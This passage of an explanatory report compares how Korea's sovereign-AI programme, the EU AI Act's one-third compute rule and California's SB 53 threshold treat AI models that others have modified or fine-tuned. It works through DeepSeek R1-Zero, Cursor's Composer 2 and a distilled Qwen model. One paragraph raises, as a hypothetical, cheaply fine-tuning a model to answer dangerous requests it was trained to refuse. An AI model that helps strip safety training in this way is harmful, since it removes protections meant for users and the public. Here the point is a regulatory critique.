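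In the end the similarity figures hardly mattered, because Naver's own technical report stated that the company had used an existing open model's weights for its video and audio encoders. (An exact copy should score 100 per cent, so the 99.5 may come from a comparison with a slightly different Qwen model.)

On 15 January the ministry eliminated two teams. NC AI missed the benchmark threshold, while Naver Cloud passed the benchmarks but failed on independence. According to the briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the second vice-minister, Ryu Je-myeong, said that a team must initialise the weights and then form them through its own training. Ryu accepted that using outside encoders is common. The problem was that Naver had left the encoder's weights frozen instead of training them itself.

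Naver replied that the encoder was a replaceable tool, that it had encoders of its own, and that the borrowed part was a small share of the model. The ministry didn't take this into account because it had already finished the evaluation. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, thinks the standard is wrong, and told Digital Today that what matters is the right to modify and operate a model independently. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University thought the decision was predictable, since the government wants these models for critical infrastructure. But he wanted more concrete criteria.

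The decision doesn't settle whether an encoder that started from Qwen's weights and then received more training would qualify. It would fail a rule requiring teams to start from freshly initialised weights, but Ryu objected to weights that hadn't been updated. The ministry said it would make the standard more specific, for example by scoring teams on their degree of direct training. A score based on compute could differ greatly from one based on how much the weights changed, because RL can use a great deal of compute and still leave most weights almost unchanged.

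Naver Cloud and NC AI declined to compete for the vacant place. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the ministry cut Motif Technologies in August, although Motif had done well on global benchmarks. The three remaining teams are now in the third stage, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. A separate 4.7 trillion won programme for frontier models is due to start a month later. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that it isn't clear how the government will divide the work between the two programmes.

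### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. A provider has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

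The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether

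$$\frac{\text{compute used for the modification}}{\text{training compute of the original model}} > \frac{1}{3}$$

This rule attaches a legal consequence to the added-compute ratio, but only when someone other than the original developer does the training. When the original developer keeps training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much training the developer adds. The rule would therefore be relevant to R1-Zero only if a company other than DeepSeek had done the RL.

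Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold replaces the ratio:

| Original model | Threshold for the modification (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| General-purpose, with systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Other general-purpose models | A third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² |

The 10²³ FLOP in the table is the Commission's usual minimum for calling a language model general-purpose. An earlier draft of the guidelines used a single threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for all modifications instead of a ratio, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. DeepSeek's distillation of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, would have come close to that threshold.

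### Why a ratio, and why a third

The Commission gives two main reasons for using a relative threshold. A given amount of new data costs more compute on a larger model, and a fixed number would therefore treat modifiers of large and small models differently. By the $6N$ formula, if the original developer trained on $D$ tokens and the modifier adds $D_{\text{new}}$, the ratio is

$$\frac{6N D_{\text{new}}}{6N D} = \frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D}$$

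The number of parameters cancels out, so for ordinary next-token training, the modifier crosses the rule's threshold by using more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. For DeepSeek-V3, a third would be 4.9 trillion tokens.

The other reason is that the Commission expects a change of this size to alter the model in ways that regulators and customers need to know about, and to involve enough new data to raise copyright questions. If the original model posed systemic risk, its developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen how the risk would change. The guidelines contain no experiment or calculation to support a threshold of a third rather than, say, a tenth.

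These reasons apply better to continued pretraining than to RL. In RL the model generates most of the text, so a large run may add little new copyrighted material. RL also uses more compute per token. At $10N$ FLOP per token, an outsider would reach a third of V3's pretraining compute after about 3 trillion tokens of RL, more than ten times the most R1-Zero could have generated.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added, rather than take on the full duties for the original model. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects this to happen only in "exceptional circumstances". In its July 2025 guidelines, it likewise predicted that few modifications would meet the test, though the number might grow. Within a year, Cursor announced a model with more post-training than pretraining.

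### What counts towards the total

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. When assessing whether a model has systemic risk, and for models that do, the provider counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. For other models, the provider counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates".

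The guidelines exclude several other costs:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model
- exploratory research and failed experiments
- training the larger model from which a smaller one is distilled
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models.

The annex on compute doesn't mention RL rollouts. They almost certainly count under the broad definition, since a rollout is synthetic data that the developer generates privately and then trains on. Whether they count under the narrow definition is less clear, because generating a rollout doesn't change any weights, although the update can't happen without it. The difference could decide a case, since generation took 89 per cent of the FLOP in *Divergent Paths*. At that share, a run that used as much compute as the original training would have a ratio of 1 if rollouts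 count and 0.11 if they don't.

Estimates only have to be accurate to within 30 per cent, and a ratio combines two of them, so a reported ratio of 0.33 could correspond to a true ratio from about 0.18 to 0.62. Developers can base their estimates on the number of tokens or on hardware use, but they have to count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

### Criticism and enforcement

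The fallback can be far stricter than the one-third ratio it replaces. A third of V3's pretraining compute is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 33 times the fallback of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. If R1-Zero's rollouts averaged more than about 17,000 tokens, an outsider who did the same training but couldn't estimate V3's compute would have exceeded the fallback. DeepSeek published enough to calculate V3's compute. But when a developer doesn't, a company that builds on its model could become a provider through training that would have stayed under the one-third limit.

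The guidelines don't explain how to treat a series of modifications. If five companies each took the previous company's model and added 30 per cent to its training compute, none would exceed the one-third threshold, yet the final model would have 3.7 times the original training compute.

Companies have also complained that distinctions such as "modification" are hard to interpret, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the 10²⁵ threshold, which dates from 2023. Raising it to 10²⁶ would also affect modifiers, because the fallback for models with systemic risk would rise tenfold too.

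The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

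### California's cumulative count

California's law regulates large models by their total training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The test is therefore

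$$C_{\text{original}} + C_{\text{added}} > 10^{26}$$

Because this rule uses a sum rather than the EU's ratio, a small amount of added training can put a model over the threshold. A base model that took 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations becomes a frontier model with 6 per cent more training, while the developer of one that took 10²⁵ can quadruple the total and still stay well below the threshold.

The law's duties fall on "frontier developers". A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the 10²⁶ definition. The most natural reading is that the person's own compute has to reach that amount, so a company that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model would have a frontier model without being a frontier developer. But the text doesn't settle this, because the 10²⁶ definition also counts the original training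 run, and someone could argue that this compute counts toward the fine-tuning company's total.

Most of the duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law gives no threshold for substantial modification, but each large developer must describe in its plan how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

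An earlier California bill, SB 1047, did set a compute threshold for fine-tuning. It had a separate category for models made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

### The same models under each rule

The table below applies the rules to three real cases, treating each as the work of an outside developer. The small fine-tune is DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last column is an invented case in which an outside developer adds 1 per cent to a base as large as the estimate for Grok 4.

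| | R1-Zero | Composer 2 | Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 1% added to a very large base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added compute (FLOP) | About 2 × 10²² | About 1.8 × 10²⁵ | At most 2.5 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Added-compute ratio | 0.6% (3.8% in GPU-hours) | About 300% | Under 3% | 1% |
| Total compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | Far below 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| New provider in the EU? | No | Yes | No | No |
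| Frontier model in California? | No | No | No | Yes |

The figure for R1-Zero assumes that rollouts average 10,000 tokens. The ratio for the Qwen model is an upper limit, based on the smallest amount of compute at which the EU normally counts a base model as general-purpose.

The rules differ most clearly in how they treat Composer 2. Cursor's training used about nine times the EU threshold for added training, but the model's total training compute is under a quarter of California's threshold. In the EU, Cursor's obligations could go beyond documentation. Kimi K2.5, at an estimated 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below the EU threshold for presuming systemic risk, while Composer 2 is above it. If these estimates are right, Cursor would be the provider of a model presumed to pose systemic risk, although Moonshot's original model was not.

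That conclusion is less secure than the table makes it look, because Cursor's shares may be shares of GPU-hours. In the earlier example of that case, the ratio falls to 1 and the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, only just over the EU's line for systemic risk. The narrow definition of compute could matter more. If generation took 89 per cent of Cursor's FLOP and didn't count, a ratio of 3 would shrink to 0.33, almost exactly the threshold. (Some of Cursor's compute went to continued pretraining, which counts in full, so the real figure would be higher.)

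The invented case has the opposite outcome. The added training is one per cent, far below the one-third threshold, but the total compute makes the resulting model a frontier model under California's law. That law's wording about a person's own compute is unclear, so the modifier may or may not have duties under it.

None of these models would meet the Korean ministry's standard, because they all started from weights that another company had trained. They would still fail even if an outside developer added a hundred times the original compute. The Korean rule concerns whether a country depends on foreign work, so it makes sense to check the starting weights, but those weights don't show how capable or dangerous the model has become.

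### Whether compute tracks capability or risk

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and the cases in the table support this. R1-Zero and the distilled Qwen model both became much better at competition mathematics, though the compute added to each was far below the EU threshold. Composer 2 had hundreds of times as much added compute as R1-Zero. Its gains were in coding, so they can't be compared directly with gains in mathematics, but it would be hard to argue that only Composer 2 changed significantly.

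This is partly because the same RL improves a strong base model more than a weak one, as in the OLMo 2 experiments. Distillation makes the mismatch worse, since the modifier gets much of the benefit of a teacher's training but the EU doesn't count that training. A practical reason to exclude it is that a company that buys or downloads a teacher's outputs may not know how much compute the teacher's training used.

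Risk may depend even less on the amount of training. A company could use a tiny fraction of the original compute to teach a model a house style, or the same amount to train it to answer dangerous requests that its developer had taught it to refuse. A compute threshold couldn't separate the two, and both would fall far below the EU's threshold of a third of the original compute.

Compute is useful to regulators because developers can estimate it before training starts. A capability test cannot be run until the model exists, and its result depends on the set-up and the number of tries. The California Legislature asks officials reviewing its definitions to favour ones that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. A compute-based definition is easy to apply early but harder for outsiders to verify, as the uncertainty about Composer shows.

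So a threshold is more useful for deciding which models need closer review than for judging how much a model has changed. The EU partly uses its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold this way. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a provider above it can argue that its model isn't among the most capable. The EU has no equally clear way to make exceptions for modified models. The guidelines call the one-third compute threshold for modifications "indicative" and say cases will be assessed individually, which leaves room to catch a small but dangerous change. The FAQ, however, presents one-third as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider.

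The numbers in both the EU and California rules may change. The European Commission says it may consider benchmarks in future when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.
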